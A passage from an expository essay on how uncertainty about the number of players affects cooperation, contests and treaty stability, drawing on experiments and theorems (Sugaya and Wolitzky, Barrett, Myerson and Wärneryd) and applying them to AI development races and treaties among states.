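De Kwaadsteniet and colleagues removed that option by having everyone decide at the same time. Students at Leiden University requested coins from a pool of 500, once for a group of exactly five and once for a group equally likely to have any size from two to eight. Beforehand, they had chosen between ways of dividing points with a stranger. These choices sorted most of them into "prosocials", who favour equal and jointly good outcomes, and "proselfs", who favour their own gain or advantage.

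When the size was known, both prosocials and proselfs asked for close to an equal share, which was 100 coins. In the first study, with 106 students whom the test could classify, both types averaged about 95. When the size was uncertain, prosocials asked for only 73 coins on average, while proselfs asked for 100. In a second study, with 71 classified students, uncertainty lowered prosocials' average request from 98 coins to 85 and raised proselfs' from 105 to 123, so there was no change overall. De Kwaadsteniet and colleagues argue that people who know the group's size all see the same obvious rule, an equal split, while people who don't know it fall back on their own dispositions.

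Even the prosocials requested more than was safe. The request that maximises the group's expected earnings is 62.5 coins, an equal share for the largest possible group. If everyone had requested 73 coins, groups of seven and eight would have destroyed the pool. If everyone had requested 85, groups of six would have destroyed it too. Uncertainty about group size made some people more careful, but that would protect the pool only if the others were also careful.

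Otsubo's theoretical paper *Group size uncertainty in common pool resource dilemmas* (2025) finds that uncertainty about group size reduces the probability of destroying a shared resource. In the experiment reported in *Threshold and Group Size Uncertainty in Common-pool Resources*, however, reducing the uncertainty from high to low raised expected earnings, but removing it completely lowered them.

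### Coordination and critical mass

The games so far reward players for leaving the effort to others. In a coordination game, such as the trust dilemma, players want to do what enough others do. *An Experimental Study Of Uncertainty In Coordination Games* (Ioannou and Makris, 2018) compared three versions of such a game. In the first, players knew everything about the game, in the second, they were privately unsure about the payoffs, and in the third, the number of players followed a Poisson distribution.

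Ioannou and Makris found that uncertainty about the number of players influenced choices more than private uncertainty about payoffs did. In an earlier paper, they reported that inexperienced players behaved as the theory of Poisson coordination games predicts. Influencing choices does not necessarily mean increasing cooperation, and Hillenbrand and Winter cite a 2015 version of this work as finding that cooperation did not change.

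De Sinopoli and colleagues make a more definite prediction about direction. In their Poisson games, a few people always take the risk, and the undecided take it too once the expected number of players passes a critical mass. One example is a protest that may become a riot. Rioters benefit if enough people join to overwhelm the police, and are arrested if not. Some activists will riot whatever happens. A larger expected crowd is likely to contain more of them, which makes it safer for others to join.

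The critical mass depends on the share of people who are certain to join and on the value of staying out. In the language website example, the critical mass was two expected people. Doubling the share who are certain to join, from one in seven to two in seven, lowers it to about 1.7. Raising the value of staying out from 0.6 to 0.7 raises it to about 2.7.

The emboldening effect comes from a larger expected number of players, not from greater uncertainty about that number. In a Poisson game, the two always increase together.

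Expecting a larger group also discourages players from cooperating when a single defection can ruin the outcome, as in the case of the suspects who might confess. Experiments with known group sizes fit this pattern. De Sinopoli and colleagues cite experiments by Van Huyck and others on a game in which the lowest effort in the group limits what everyone earns. Effort fell to the minimum in large groups, while pairs could sustain high effort. Weber found that large groups could do better if they grew gradually and newcomers learned what the group had done before.

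### What decides the sign

Peña and Nöldeke (2016), in *Variability in group size and the evolution of collective action*, explain why these results differ. They study a large population where the behaviour that earns more becomes more common, but their conditions apply equally to players who calculate their best choice. They write down what a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting for each possible number of other cooperators, then examine the shape of that sequence.

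More variation in the group sizes that players experience favours cooperation if the gain from cooperating is convex in the number of other cooperators. This means that as the number rises, each increase in the gain is at least as large as the one before, or each decrease is no larger. If the gain is concave, variation discourages cooperation. In the volunteer's dilemma, where b is the benefit of having a volunteer and c is the cost of volunteering, the gain is convex because it drops from b − c when nobody else volunteers to −c when one other player does, then stays at −c however many more volunteer.

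The result applies to experienced group sizes with a fixed average. More variation in actual group sizes also raises the average experienced size, so the slope of the sequence matters too. If each contribution is worth more than the last, as when each effort builds on earlier ones, larger groups and more varied ones both favour cooperation. In the volunteer's dilemma, the effects of size and variation conflict. Peña and Nöldeke show that with a cost of about 21% of the benefit and an average size of five, cooperation falls as actual group sizes vary more but rises as experienced sizes vary more.

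Volunteering rates can differ even when the group sizes players experience have the same mean and variance. Peña and Nöldeke compare a player who may be in a group of 2, 4 or 6 with one who may be in a group of 3, 4 or 7, using probabilities that give both cases the same mean and variance. When the cost is one-sixth of the benefit, the volunteering rate is about 57% in the first case and 51% in the second. The difference comes largely from the chance of having only one other player in the group, which affects volunteering more than the chance of having many.

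Larger groups do not always weaken the incentive to cooperate. In *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke consider a good that is lost if more than a given number of players shirk. If cooperating requires a small enough sacrifice, the game has a stable equilibrium in which each player becomes more likely to cooperate as the group grows.

When a good needs several contributors but not all of them, the sequence is neither convex nor concave, and there is no general answer. Suppose the good takes two volunteers, and each of the others volunteers half the time. A player's effort matters only if exactly one other player volunteers. The chance of that is 0.5 with two others, but it averages 0.44 if one or three others are equally likely, so uncertainty about the group's size discourages volunteering. If the others volunteer 80% of the time,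 the same uncertainty raises the chance from 0.32 to 0.45 and encourages volunteering. This may be why Au's experiment and the one in Bonn suggest opposite effects.

The trust dilemma is at the other extreme, because restraint succeeds only if everybody holds back. Peña and Nöldeke note that such games have the same convex shape as the volunteer's dilemma once one counts defectors instead of cooperators. In the earlier example, a government should hold back if the chance that nobody else races is at least two-thirds. If each of the others holds back with probability 0.9, a government facing exactly four others should race, because the chance that all four hold back is 0.656. If it is equally likely to face two or six others, the average is still four, but the chance that nobody else races is just above two-thirds, so it should hold back.

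That answer applies to a player who was certain to be in the game. A player with a size-biased belief gives the larger group a probability of 0.7, which lowers the chance to 0.615, so the player should race.

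## Do rivals compete harder when they do not know how many they face?

A player who has decided to race must also decide how much to spend on winning. Economists study this choice with contest models, in which players pay for their effort whether or not they win. Lobbying and races to develop a new product are standard examples. In the most common version, the Tullock contest, a player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so a company that does a third of all the research has a one-in-three chance.

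### Effort in a contest

Let V be the value of the prize, x a player's own effort, k the number of rivals and y the effort of each rival. A player who cares only about the average result has an expected payoff of

V · x/(x + ky) − x.

One more unit of effort costs 1 and raises the chance of winning by ky/(x + ky)². The player keeps adding effort until that gain, multiplied by V, has fallen to 1. If everyone behaves alike, y equals x, and each player spends V · k/(k + 1)². A player who doesn't know k averages over its possible values, which gives

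x = V · E[k/(k + 1)²].

A player spends 0.25V against one rival, 0.222V against two, and 0.188V against three. A player with no rivals spends nothing, because it wins anyway.

Suppose that groups of two and four are equally common. A player with a size-biased belief assigns a probability of two-thirds to being in a group of four and spends 0.208V, compared with 0.222V in a group of exactly three. Most of this drop comes from learning that the group is probably large, since a player who gave the two sizes equal odds would spend 0.219V.

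Uncertainty can also raise effort when the average number of rivals each player expects is held fixed, as in the Bonn experiment. A player who knows there are five rivals spends 0.139V, while one who thinks one rival and nine rivals are equally likely spends 0.17V.

Lim and Matros (2009), in *Contests with a stochastic number of players*, studied a fixed pool of candidates who each take part with the same probability. They found that when the pool has more than two members, individual spending first rises and then falls as that probability increases. Candidates have less reason to spend when they are unlikely to face rivals, but they also spend less when they expect many rivals, because each has little chance of winning. With six candidates and a prize worth V, the formula gives a peak of about 0.199V each, when the probability of taking part is about 0.43. If all six take part, they spend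 1.19V in total, which is more than the prize is worth.

### Variation and ignorance

A group that knows it has n members spends V(1 − 1/n) in total. A third member adds V/6 to the total, but a fourth adds only V/12. Groups that vary in size around three therefore spend less on average than groups of exactly three (0.625V versus 0.667V in the example).

Myerson and Wärneryd (2006), in *Population uncertainty in contests*, proved in general that if at least one player is certain to take part, total spending is strictly lower when the number of players is uncertain than when it is fixed at the same average. They suggest that this may help explain why measured spending on lobbying and similar contests is so much lower than other theories predict.

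The theorem can fail when there may be no players. If there are either no players or two, with equal probability, the average is one and expected spending is 0.25V, whereas a single player who knew it was alone would spend nothing. A Poisson distribution always leaves some chance of no players, so the theorem does not cover it. Kahana and Klunover showed in *A note on Poisson contests* that uncertainty still lowers total effort there if the average is at least two and returns to effort do not increase. With an average of three, players spend 0.539V in total.

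In this contest, variation in the number of rivals lowers effort, but not knowing the number has no effect on average. The theorem doesn't isolate the effect of not knowing, because it compares a number that varies with one that doesn't. Suppose instead that players in the groups of two and four learn the size of their group before spending anything. Each pair then spends 0.5V in total and each group of four spends 0.75V, so the average is 0.625V, exactly what it was when nobody knew.

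Jiao (2011), in *Essays on Contests Design with Stochastic Entry and Information Disclosure*, worked out how far this result extends. Let f(x) be the weight that effort x carries in the contest, where a player's chance of winning is their share of the total weight. The effect of telling players how many rivals they face depends on the ratio H(x) = f(x)/f′(x), where f′ is the rate at which weight grows with effort. If H is linear, as in any Tullock contest, telling them doesn't change average effort. If H is concave, telling them raises average effort, because learning that there are few rivals encourages players more than learning that there are many discourages them. If H is convex, telling them lowers it.

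An organiser who prefers to keep the number of contestants secret may be unable to do so. Lim and Matros found that an organiser who sees the number before deciding whether to reveal it always ends up revealing it. An organiser with two contestants gains by revealing the number, because each contestant tries hardest when there is exactly one rival. Contestants would then take silence as a sign of a less favourable number, which gives an organiser with three contestants a reason to reveal it too, and so on.

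### When luck decides the winner

Myerson and Wärneryd's theorem can fail when luck plays a different role. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020) studies tournaments in which the player with the highest sum of effort and luck wins. It holds the average number of players fixed and assumes there are always at least two. More uncertainty about the number then lowers total effort if luck follows a distribution such as the normal, but raises it if luck follows a Pareto distribution, in which extreme values are much more common.

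Under Ryvkin and Drugov's equations, total effort is proportional to 1/(n + 1) for n players if luck follows a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 1 and the cost of effort rises with the square of effort. Total effort therefore falls as players join, because it becomes more likely that one of them will have luck too great for anyone else's effort to overcome. On this scale, total effort is 0.25 in groups of exactly three but averages 0.267 when groups of two and four are equally common, about 7% more.

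This exception may well apply to research races. Ryvkin and Drugov point out that innovation depends on rare breakthroughs among many failed attempts, which makes the value of inventions heavy-tailed. But the evidence is thin, because they knew of only one experiment that varied the distribution of luck, and it did not include a heavy-tailed one.

### What people do in contest experiments

People in contest experiments usually spend far more than theory predicts. Sheremeta (2013) reviewed the literature in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* and found a median excess of 72%. In nearly all of those experiments, the experimenters told participants how many rivals they had.

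In *Contests with group size uncertainty*, Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2016) did not tell participants how many rivals they faced. Each member of a fixed pool took part with a known probability, and the experiment varied the pool's size and the probability. Participants spent about what the theory predicts, except when the pool was large and participation was likely, when they spent substantially more. They showed no sign of overspending when they had a real chance of being alone. Boosey and colleagues explain this partly by suggesting that people enjoy winning more when there are more rivals to beat.

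In a later experiment, participants chose whether to compete. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, put 216 students at Florida State University into groups of six for 41 rounds. In each round, a student could enter a contest for 120 points or take a guaranteed payment, which was 6 points in some sessions and 48 in others. Before spending anything, entrants in half the sessions learned how many others had entered. The table gives averages for rounds 26 to 40, when behaviour had settled down.

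| Payment for staying out | Entrants told the number? | Entry, predicted | Entry, observed | Spending per entrant, predicted | Spending per entrant, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | Yes | 77% | 57% | 19.9 | 35.4 |
| 6 points | No | 77% | 48% | 19.9 | 44.6 |
| 48 points | Yes | 23% | 37% | 20.5 | 45.7 |
| 48 points | No | 23% | 36% | 20.5 | 28.9 |

Entrants overspent in all four cases. When staying out paid 48 points, telling entrants how many had entered raised their average spending from 28.9 points to 45.7, although the theory predicts no effect. The average rose even though entrants who learned that they were alone could win without spending anything, because those who learned that they had one or two rivals overspent by more than enough to offset this. When staying out paid 6 points, telling entrants the number lowered average spending, but the difference was not statistically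 significant.

Some of the apparent overspending comes from the unexpected number of entrants. At the 36% entry rate in the last row, the formula predicts 23.6 points rather than 20.5, so people who did not know how many had entered overspent by about 23%. Boosey and colleagues attribute the rest of the pattern to pleasure in winning and to regret among those who give up a guaranteed payment and then lose. They suggest concealing the number of entrants when spending is wasteful, as in duplicated research, and disclosing it when spending is useful.

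*Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty* (Stäbler, 2024) reports that other experiments have mostly found that disclosure makes no difference to average effort. The large effect in the third and fourth rows therefore probably depends on people having paid a high price to enter.

Stäbler's own experiment let contestants spend on sabotaging their rivals' work as well as on improving their own. Hiding the number of contestants left average effort and sabotage roughly unchanged, but groups achieved more whenever a contestant had at least a 6% chance of being alone. Contestants who were alone without knowing it worked hard and had no rivals to sabotage them. A developer may likewise keep racing after its last rival has gone if it fears that one remains.

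### Why firms may do the opposite

In a Cournot model, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. De Sinopoli, Künstler and colleagues (2022), in *Poisson–Cournot games*, made the number of firms Poisson. The price is 1 minus total output, or zero if output exceeds 1, and production costs nothing. A firm that produces q while each of k rivals produces q′ earns

q · max(0, 1 − kq′ − q).

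When firms know there are n of them, each produces 1/(n + 1). De Sinopoli and colleagues prove that when the number is uncertain and the expected number is three or more, firms produce more than this in every equilibrium. With an expected number of three, there are two equilibria, in which each firm produces about 0.293 or 0.364, compared with 0.25 when firms know there are exactly three.

A firm in a Poisson game with an average of three firms expects three rivals rather than two, which is a reason to produce less. But if there are many rivals, the price is zero whatever the firm does, so the firm can ignore that possibility and plan for the cases in which it makes money. In the equilibrium where each firm produces 0.293, the price is zero if a firm has three or more rivals, which has a probability of 58%. The firm therefore acts as if it had at most two. When the expected number of firms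 is small, the extra expected rival can matter more, and firms then produce less than they would if they knew the number. With an average of one, each firm produces 0.4, whereas a firm that knew it was alone would produce 0.5.

The Poisson contest of Kahana and Klunover uses the same distribution and gives the opposite result, so the difference must come from the payoffs. A contestant cannot recover its effort however many rivals turn up, and more effort always raises its chance of winning if there is at least one, so it cannot ignore the crowded cases. The payoffs also differ when no rivals turn up, because a firm then wants to produce a great deal while a contestant wants to make no effort.

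The result depends on production being free or nearly free. De Sinopoli and colleagues show that firms still overproduce when costs are low enough, but the costs may have to be very low. If each unit costs 0.1, a tenth of the highest possible price, firms in the example produce about 0.213 each, less than the 0.225 they would produce if there were exactly three. Building advanced AI is expensive whether or not it pays off, so the contest seems the closer comparison.

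### What a dangerous race adds

In these models, losing contestants forfeit only what they spent. In a race for a technology that gives the winner a decisive lead, they could lose much more. Suppose a player loses L if a rival wins. Winning now gains the prize V and avoids that loss, so effort rises to (V + L) · E[k/(k + 1)²], which is double the earlier level if L equals V. Staying out is no longer safe, because a player who stays out also loses L if a rival wins.

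The models also leave out the harm that haste does to everyone. Suppose each unit of effort does damage worth 0.5 to every player, including the one who makes it. Three players who know there are three of them would each cut their effort from 0.222V to 0.148V, because a unit now costs the player who makes it 1.5 instead of 1. But it costs the group 2.5, so they still race harder than is good for the group.

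Both changes multiply effort by the same factor whether or not players know how many rivals they face, so the earlier comparisons still hold. This would not be true if the harm depended mainly on how hasty the winner was, because a few reckless players could then matter more than the total.

A Tullock contest also rules out mutual restraint. If everyone else did nothing, the smallest effort would win the whole prize, so somebody would always make that effort. Adding damage in proportion to effort does not change this, because a tiny effort does only tiny damage. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium only if winning is dangerous enough to cancel most of the prize, as it is for the government that races alone in the trust dilemma.

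## Can repeated dealings sustain cooperation when an unknown number of players always defect?

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of losing the others' cooperation can keep players from defecting. This threat is much less effective in a large group if some players are commitment types who always defect and nobody knows how many there are.

The basic result is the folk theorem, which applies when players care enough about the future and see everything the others do. Subject to a technical condition, any feasible outcome can then be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma between two governments, each gets 14 a round if both hold back. A government that races gets 18 once, and then 10 in every later round if the other responds by racing forever, so it gains 4 now and loses 4 in each later round. If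 δ is the weight it puts on the next round relative to this one, the later losses add up to 4δ/(1 − δ), so holding back is at least as good as racing when δ is at least one half.

Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, points out that the patience required does not depend on the number of players, so by this argument cooperation is no harder in a large group. But the argument assumes that everyone sees every action, which is implausible in a large group.

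### Cooperation among strangers

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when its members know only their own experience. In the standard model, each player meets a random partner each round and plays a prisoner's dilemma with them. Players see what their partner does but not who the partner is, and they learn nothing about the other pairs.

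A player who meets a defector cannot find that person again, but can defect against whoever comes next. Under a contagion strategy, players cooperate until someone defects against them, and then defect against everybody. Their later partners do the same, so the defection spreads until it reaches the person who started it. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first. On average, one defection reaches nearly all of a group of 100 in about nine rounds, and nearly all of a group of 10,000 in about 16, so the patience players need rises slowly with the size of the group.

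The weakness is that players may not carry out the punishment. Somebody who meets a defection in the first round knows that few others have seen one, and may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread of defection. Kandori's strategy overcomes this if a player loses enough by cooperating with a defector, but Pei (2023) notes in *Lecture 16* that the necessary loss becomes implausibly large as the group grows.

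Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved the problem by making the punishment milder. After each round, a public amnesty may return everyone to cooperation. Ellison sets the chance of an amnesty so that a player who has met no defection is only just willing to cooperate. Once a contagion has begun, one more defector makes less difference to its spread, so a player who has met a defection prefers to defect too. If an occasional mistake starts a contagion, the next amnesty ends it.

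Repeated dealings do not protect cooperation against a player who always defects. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) quotes Ellison's warning that contagion would not support cooperation if a single player were "crazy" and always defected. Ellison thought that in large populations the assumption that everybody is rational may be "both very important to the conclusions and fairly implausible".

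Pei explains why a permanent defector does more harm than a series of accidents. When defections are accidental, a player can expect nearly everyone to cooperate after an amnesty. But permanent defectors restart the contagion at once, and a player who has met many defections may conclude that such defectors are common and that cooperating is pointless.

### A defection that looks like one more bad player

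Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that no strategy can avoid Ellison's problem in large groups under certain conditions, which many groups plausibly meet.

In the model, each player is either rational or a commitment type who always defects. Everyone knows the probability of each possible number of commitment types, but not the actual number or who they are. The game is anonymous, which here means that a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many others take each action. Players may have any amount of information about others' past actions, up to a perfect record.

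Suppose n players are commitment types, who always defect, and a rational player considers defecting in every round too. If the player does so, everyone else sees exactly what they would have seen with n + 1 commitment types, so they cannot tell that a rational player has deviated.

Whether the others can respond to it depends on how well they can predict the number. Let qₙ be the probability, from a rational player's point of view, that n of the others are commitment types. If that player starts to defect, the probability that exactly n people always defect becomes qₙ₋₁. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the distance between the two distributions by

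Δ = the largest value of |Σ (qₙ − qₙ₋₁)|,

where the sum can run over any set of numbers n. In words, Δ is the most by which one player's deviation can change the probability of any event that depends on how many people always defect. When the distribution has a single peak, Δ is simply the probability of the most likely number.

If each player in a large group has a small, independent chance of being a commitment type, the number of commitment types is approximately Poisson. When the expected number is one, Δ is 1/e, or about 0.37. For a larger expected number n, Δ is about 1/√(2πn), which is 0.08 when n is 25.

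The table applies this to a group that punishes everybody whenever there are more permanent defectors than expected. This trigger is at least as sensitive to one player's deviation as any other trigger based on the number of defectors.

| Expected number of commitment types | Δ | Chance of punishment if no rational player deviates | Chance if one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 26% | 63% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 37% | 57% |
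| 25 | 0.08 | 45% | 53% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 47% | 51% |

When 25 players are expected to always defect, the group punishes itself almost half the time even if everyone else cooperates. If one of the others starts to defect, the chance of punishment rises by only eight percentage points.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's Lemma 1 turns this into a limit on payoffs. Let Rₙ be the average payoff of a rational player when there are n commitment types, and Bₙ that of a commitment type, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rational player who always defects gets Bₙ₊₁ when n of the others are commitment types. In an equilibrium this cannot be better than following the strategy, so

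Σ qₙRₙ ≥ Σ qₙBₙ₊₁.

The right-hand side is the average of the commitment types' payoffs under the shifted distribution. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, shifting the distribution can lower that average by no more than Δ. Therefore

Σ qₙRₙ ≥ Σ qₙBₙ − Δ.

So commitment types cannot do better than rational players by more than Δ on average. If they did, rational players would copy them.

The remaining step assumes that defection is pairwise dominant, meaning that whenever one player defects and another cooperates, the defector gets more by at least some fixed amount c, whatever everybody else does. Commitment types then earn more than rational players by at least c times how often rational players cooperate. This difference cannot be much more than Δ, so rational players must rarely cooperate. The exact limit on how often they do is Δ(1 + c)/c.

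Sugaya and Wolitzky call the distribution of commitment types smooth if Δ approaches zero as the group grows. This happens if each player independently has the same fixed chance of being a commitment type, however small. They prove that if the distribution is smooth and there is a pairwise dominant way to defect, average payoffs in every Nash equilibrium approach what players would get if everyone always defected. More patience or a better record of who did what doesn't help. The other players cannot tell whether someone chose to defect or was always going to, and in an anonymous game they cannot punish a defector of either kind without punishing everybody.

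Commitment types need not be irrational or hostile. In a related result about firms that sell the same product, the commitment types produce as much as they would without a cartel, and Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest that they may not know that the others are trying to collude. Total profits still fall to zero as the number of firms grows. A hidden player that has never heard of an agreement could damage cooperation in the same way.

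### What it costs not to know the number

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, an earlier version of the paper, stress that their result depends on the number of bad players being uncertain, and does not require it to be large. They also give a tighter limit for the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used for the two governments, the average payoff that rational players can expect is at most

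10 + 8Δ,

where 10 is the payoff when everyone races. With one commitment type expected in a large group, the limit is about 12.9. Contagion among very patient players would give them about 11.5, because it pays only when there are no commitment types at all. With 25 expected, no strategy can give them more than about 10.6.

Suppose everyone in a group of 100 knows that exactly ten players always defect. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect, though they have not proved it, that patient rational players could keep cooperating with everyone they meet. Their average payoff would then be about 13.2, slightly below the 14 they would get in a group with no defectors. If instead each of the 100 players independently has a 10% chance of always defecting, the average number of defectors is still ten, but rational players can expect a payoff of at most about 11.1.

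The reason is that each extra defection has to reduce the group's gains from cooperation. With these payoffs, commitment types' earnings exceed 10 by at least twice as much as rational players' earnings do. To deter a rational player from copying them at every possible number of commitment types, the group would have to halve its gains with each additional one. Those gains would be at most 4 with no commitment types, 2 with one, 1 with two, and almost nothing with ten. But a group that knows there are ten commitment types can keep nearly all its gains and withdraw cooperation only if an eleventh defector appears.

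Players can notice a change in the number of commitment types without knowing the number, as an example in both versions of the paper shows. Suppose everybody knows that the number is even but has no idea how large it is. One rational player who always defects would make it odd, and a group with good enough records would notice immediately. In this case Δ is 1, so the bound rules nothing out, however large and unpredictable the number is. Sugaya and Wolitzky call the example artificial, and it is hard to think of a real group with such knowledge.

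A more practical response is to form smaller groups. If the gains from trade rise in proportion to group size and each player has a 1% chance of being bad, the best group size for patient players who use contagion is about 100. A group of that size has only a 37% chance of having no bad players, but in a smaller group the loss in trade would outweigh the benefit of a lower risk of bad players.

### Where the theorem stops

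The theorem describes what happens as groups become very large. With few players and few likely defectors, Δ is so large that the limit on payoffs exceeds what full cooperation would give.

The theorem also requires defection to beat cooperation pairwise, which it does in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the trust dilemma. In a large group with the trust dilemma's payoffs, players do better by cooperating once more than two-thirds of the others cooperate, so the theorem does not apply. Players could keep cooperating without any punishment, even if some always defect, provided they expect enough of the others to cooperate.

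Sugaya and Wolitzky also assume that no two players' types are more closely linked than any others'. If two allies either both ran secret projects or both abstained, the other players could learn about one by checking its ally, which would make a deviation by either ally easier to spot.

Whether players are anonymous matters most. If players can recognise their partners, they can use grim trigger separately against each one, so a permanent defector ruins only its own relationships. Wolitzky explains that this works when each pair meets often. When pairs seldom meet, cooperation fails again, because players learn about one partner at a time and any punishment comes too late to matter. Letting partners talk before they act can restore cooperation, since they can warn each other about defectors, and news of defectors then spreads much faster than it would through direct experience.

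### Rewards and fines

When group members can identify each other, they can reward those who contribute or penalise those who don't. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) dropped the assumption of anonymity in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* and found that these two methods have very different effects.

The new condition is that defection is population dominant, meaning that a defector always gets more than the group's average, by an amount that grows with the share of players who do something else. If commitment types take a population dominant action and their distribution is smooth, rational players in a large group almost always take it too. The proof is nearly the same as before. Commitment types do better than average, but a rational player can copy them almost unnoticed, so in equilibrium rational players must do about as well as commitment types.

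Suppose that members of a group can work for the common good or shirk, and can also send each other money, with a small fee on every transfer. An agreement to reward only those who work collapses in a large group, because a member who shirks and sends nothing still ends up better off than average. The shirker avoids both the work and the payments, while the others' rewards only move money among themselves, less the fees, and so make them no richer on average.

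Fines work because they can push a shirker's payoff below the average without hurting everyone else as much. Rational players then have a reason to act differently from commitment types. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse, which shows that their negative result cannot extend much further. If everyone sees all actions and some outcome gives rational players more than commitment types, patient players can generally sustain such an outcome.

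Rewards can succeed if they come from outside the group. A single rich sponsor whom everyone knows to be rational can pay only the members who work. If there are many sponsors and each might be a commitment type who never pays, the scheme fails again as the numbers grow.

Excluding defectors may not be enough to sustain cooperation if they still benefit when other people cooperate. Suppose that each act of cooperation lowers the player's payoff by C, raises their partner's by B and raises every other member's by X. Always defecting is population dominant if X is greater than (B − C)/2. If C is 2 and B is 6, cooperation in a large group fails once X exceeds 2, because defectors gain so much from cooperation between other people. If a pause in AI development lowers everyone's risk equally, it resembles the extreme case in which X equals B, so refusing to cooperate with a defector would be a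 weak penalty.

Some field evidence fits the emphasis on penalties. Wolitzky describes research by Miguel and Gugerty in rural western Kenya, where ethnically diverse areas had less school funding and worse-maintained wells. School committees in those areas also put less pressure on parents who had fallen behind with their fees. Miguel and Gugerty think sanctions work within ethnic groups but not across them. The pattern alone doesn't prove this, but laboratory experiments in Uganda are consistent with it. Participants were more generous to members of their own ethnic group only when the recipient could see who was giving.

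### A treaty among a few states

A treaty among a few states is very different from the large, anonymous group in the theorem. Suppose five states sign, and each independently has a 10% chance of being a commitment type. A rational state then believes with probability 0.66 that none of the other four is a commitment type, so Δ is 0.66. The limit of 10 + 8Δ is about 15.2, which is more than the 14 that full restraint would bring, so the theorem does not rule out cooperation. Grim trigger aimed at the whole group would still be a bad choice, because the rational state sees a 34% chance that a commitment type would set it off.

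States can usually do better than that because they can identify each other. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe the threat of exclusion or punishment as a powerful support for cooperation in small groups whose members can observe each other accurately. If inspectors can show which party broke the treaty, the others can punish that party and keep cooperating among themselves.

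The argument about one more bad player is relevant when the parties to a treaty can count every secret AI project, perhaps from missing chips, but cannot tell who owns them. Hidden players outside the treaty then act as the commitment types, and a hidden defector inside it adds one to the count.

This gives a hidden defector more cover when the parties expect more hidden players. If the number is Poisson with a mean of 0.1, Δ is 0.9. A single secret project would be a surprise, and a threat to end the treaty when one appears could deter cheating. If the mean is four, Δ is 0.2, so cheating can raise the chance that the treaty ends by at most 20 percentage points. The threat would then deter a party only if its loss from the treaty ending were at least about five times its gain from cheating. These figures assume a perfect count, and missed projects would weaken the threat further. Evidence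 about who owns a project is therefore much more useful than evidence that one exists.

The difference between rewards and fines partly applies to states. Scher and colleagues' proposal to offer reluctant states access to AI infrastructure resembles the scheme with a rich sponsor, so it could work if those states trust the main powers to provide it. A promise by many members to compensate one another would be less reliable. Sanctions need enough states willing to impose them, and those states may bear some of the cost.

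All of these models also assume there will be another round in which to punish defection. A secret project that gained a decisive lead could end the game before the other players responded, however patient they were.

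## When is a treaty worth keeping if someone may be breaking it unseen?

No higher authority can make a state sign a treaty or keep one. A treaty therefore lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that every party does better by keeping it than by leaving or cheating. The economist Scott Barrett has modelled such treaties since the early 1990s, mostly for environmental problems. In these models, a treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability).

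### Why stable treaties are often small

A study published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization works through one of Barrett's examples. Ten identical countries each decide how much pollution to cut. Each unit cut by any country is worth 10 to every country, and a country that cuts q units pays 0.125q². A country acting alone cuts 40 units. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for the group, so each cuts 80 units in a treaty of two, 120 in a treaty of three, and so on.

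| Members | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

A member of a four-country treaty gets 5,600, but it would get 6,200 by leaving and becoming an outsider to the remaining treaty of three. A member of a three-country treaty gets 4,600 whether it stays or leaves. The treaty can therefore hold at most three countries, although each country would get 20,000 if all ten joined. A member's gain from staying in a treaty of s countries is proportional to (s − 1)(3 − s), so the limit is three however many countries share the problem.

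With other payoff formulas, stable treaties can be any size, from no members to every country. But Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found with two models that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. If one of many members leaves, the others lose very little, so it is in their interest to respond only mildly, which doesn't deter anyone from leaving.

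Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, adds that cooperation is often hardest to sustain when it would achieve the most. In those cases free riding is so advantageous that only a severe penalty would deter it, and severe penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett also doubts that the folk theorem applies to treaties, because it assumes that the parties will carry out a punishment even if all of them would rather renegotiate. If they can renegotiate, full cooperation may be impossible with three or more players.

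### Leaving in secret

Hidden players change neither stability condition in the pollution example. An undetected polluter lowers every country's payoff by the same amount, whether or not that country is in the treaty, so no member gains a new reason to leave. Internal stability weakens when a hidden player can destroy the gains from restraint, because the loss then falls mainly on the countries that restrained themselves. External stability also becomes less informative, because members cannot know whether a hidden player would join on better terms and cannot offer it any.

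A hidden defector is a bigger problem in this example. Countries stay in the treaty because the others cut less when somebody leaves, but the others can respond only if they notice. Suppose one member of a three-country treaty secretly cuts 40 units instead of 120. Its payoff rises from 4,600 to 5,400. If the others find out and treat it as having left, it gets 4,600, the same as for complying, so only certain detection would remove the temptation. In a treaty of two, a cheat gets 4,200 if undetected and 3,800 if caught, compared with 4,000 for complying, so a detection probability of 50% is enough.

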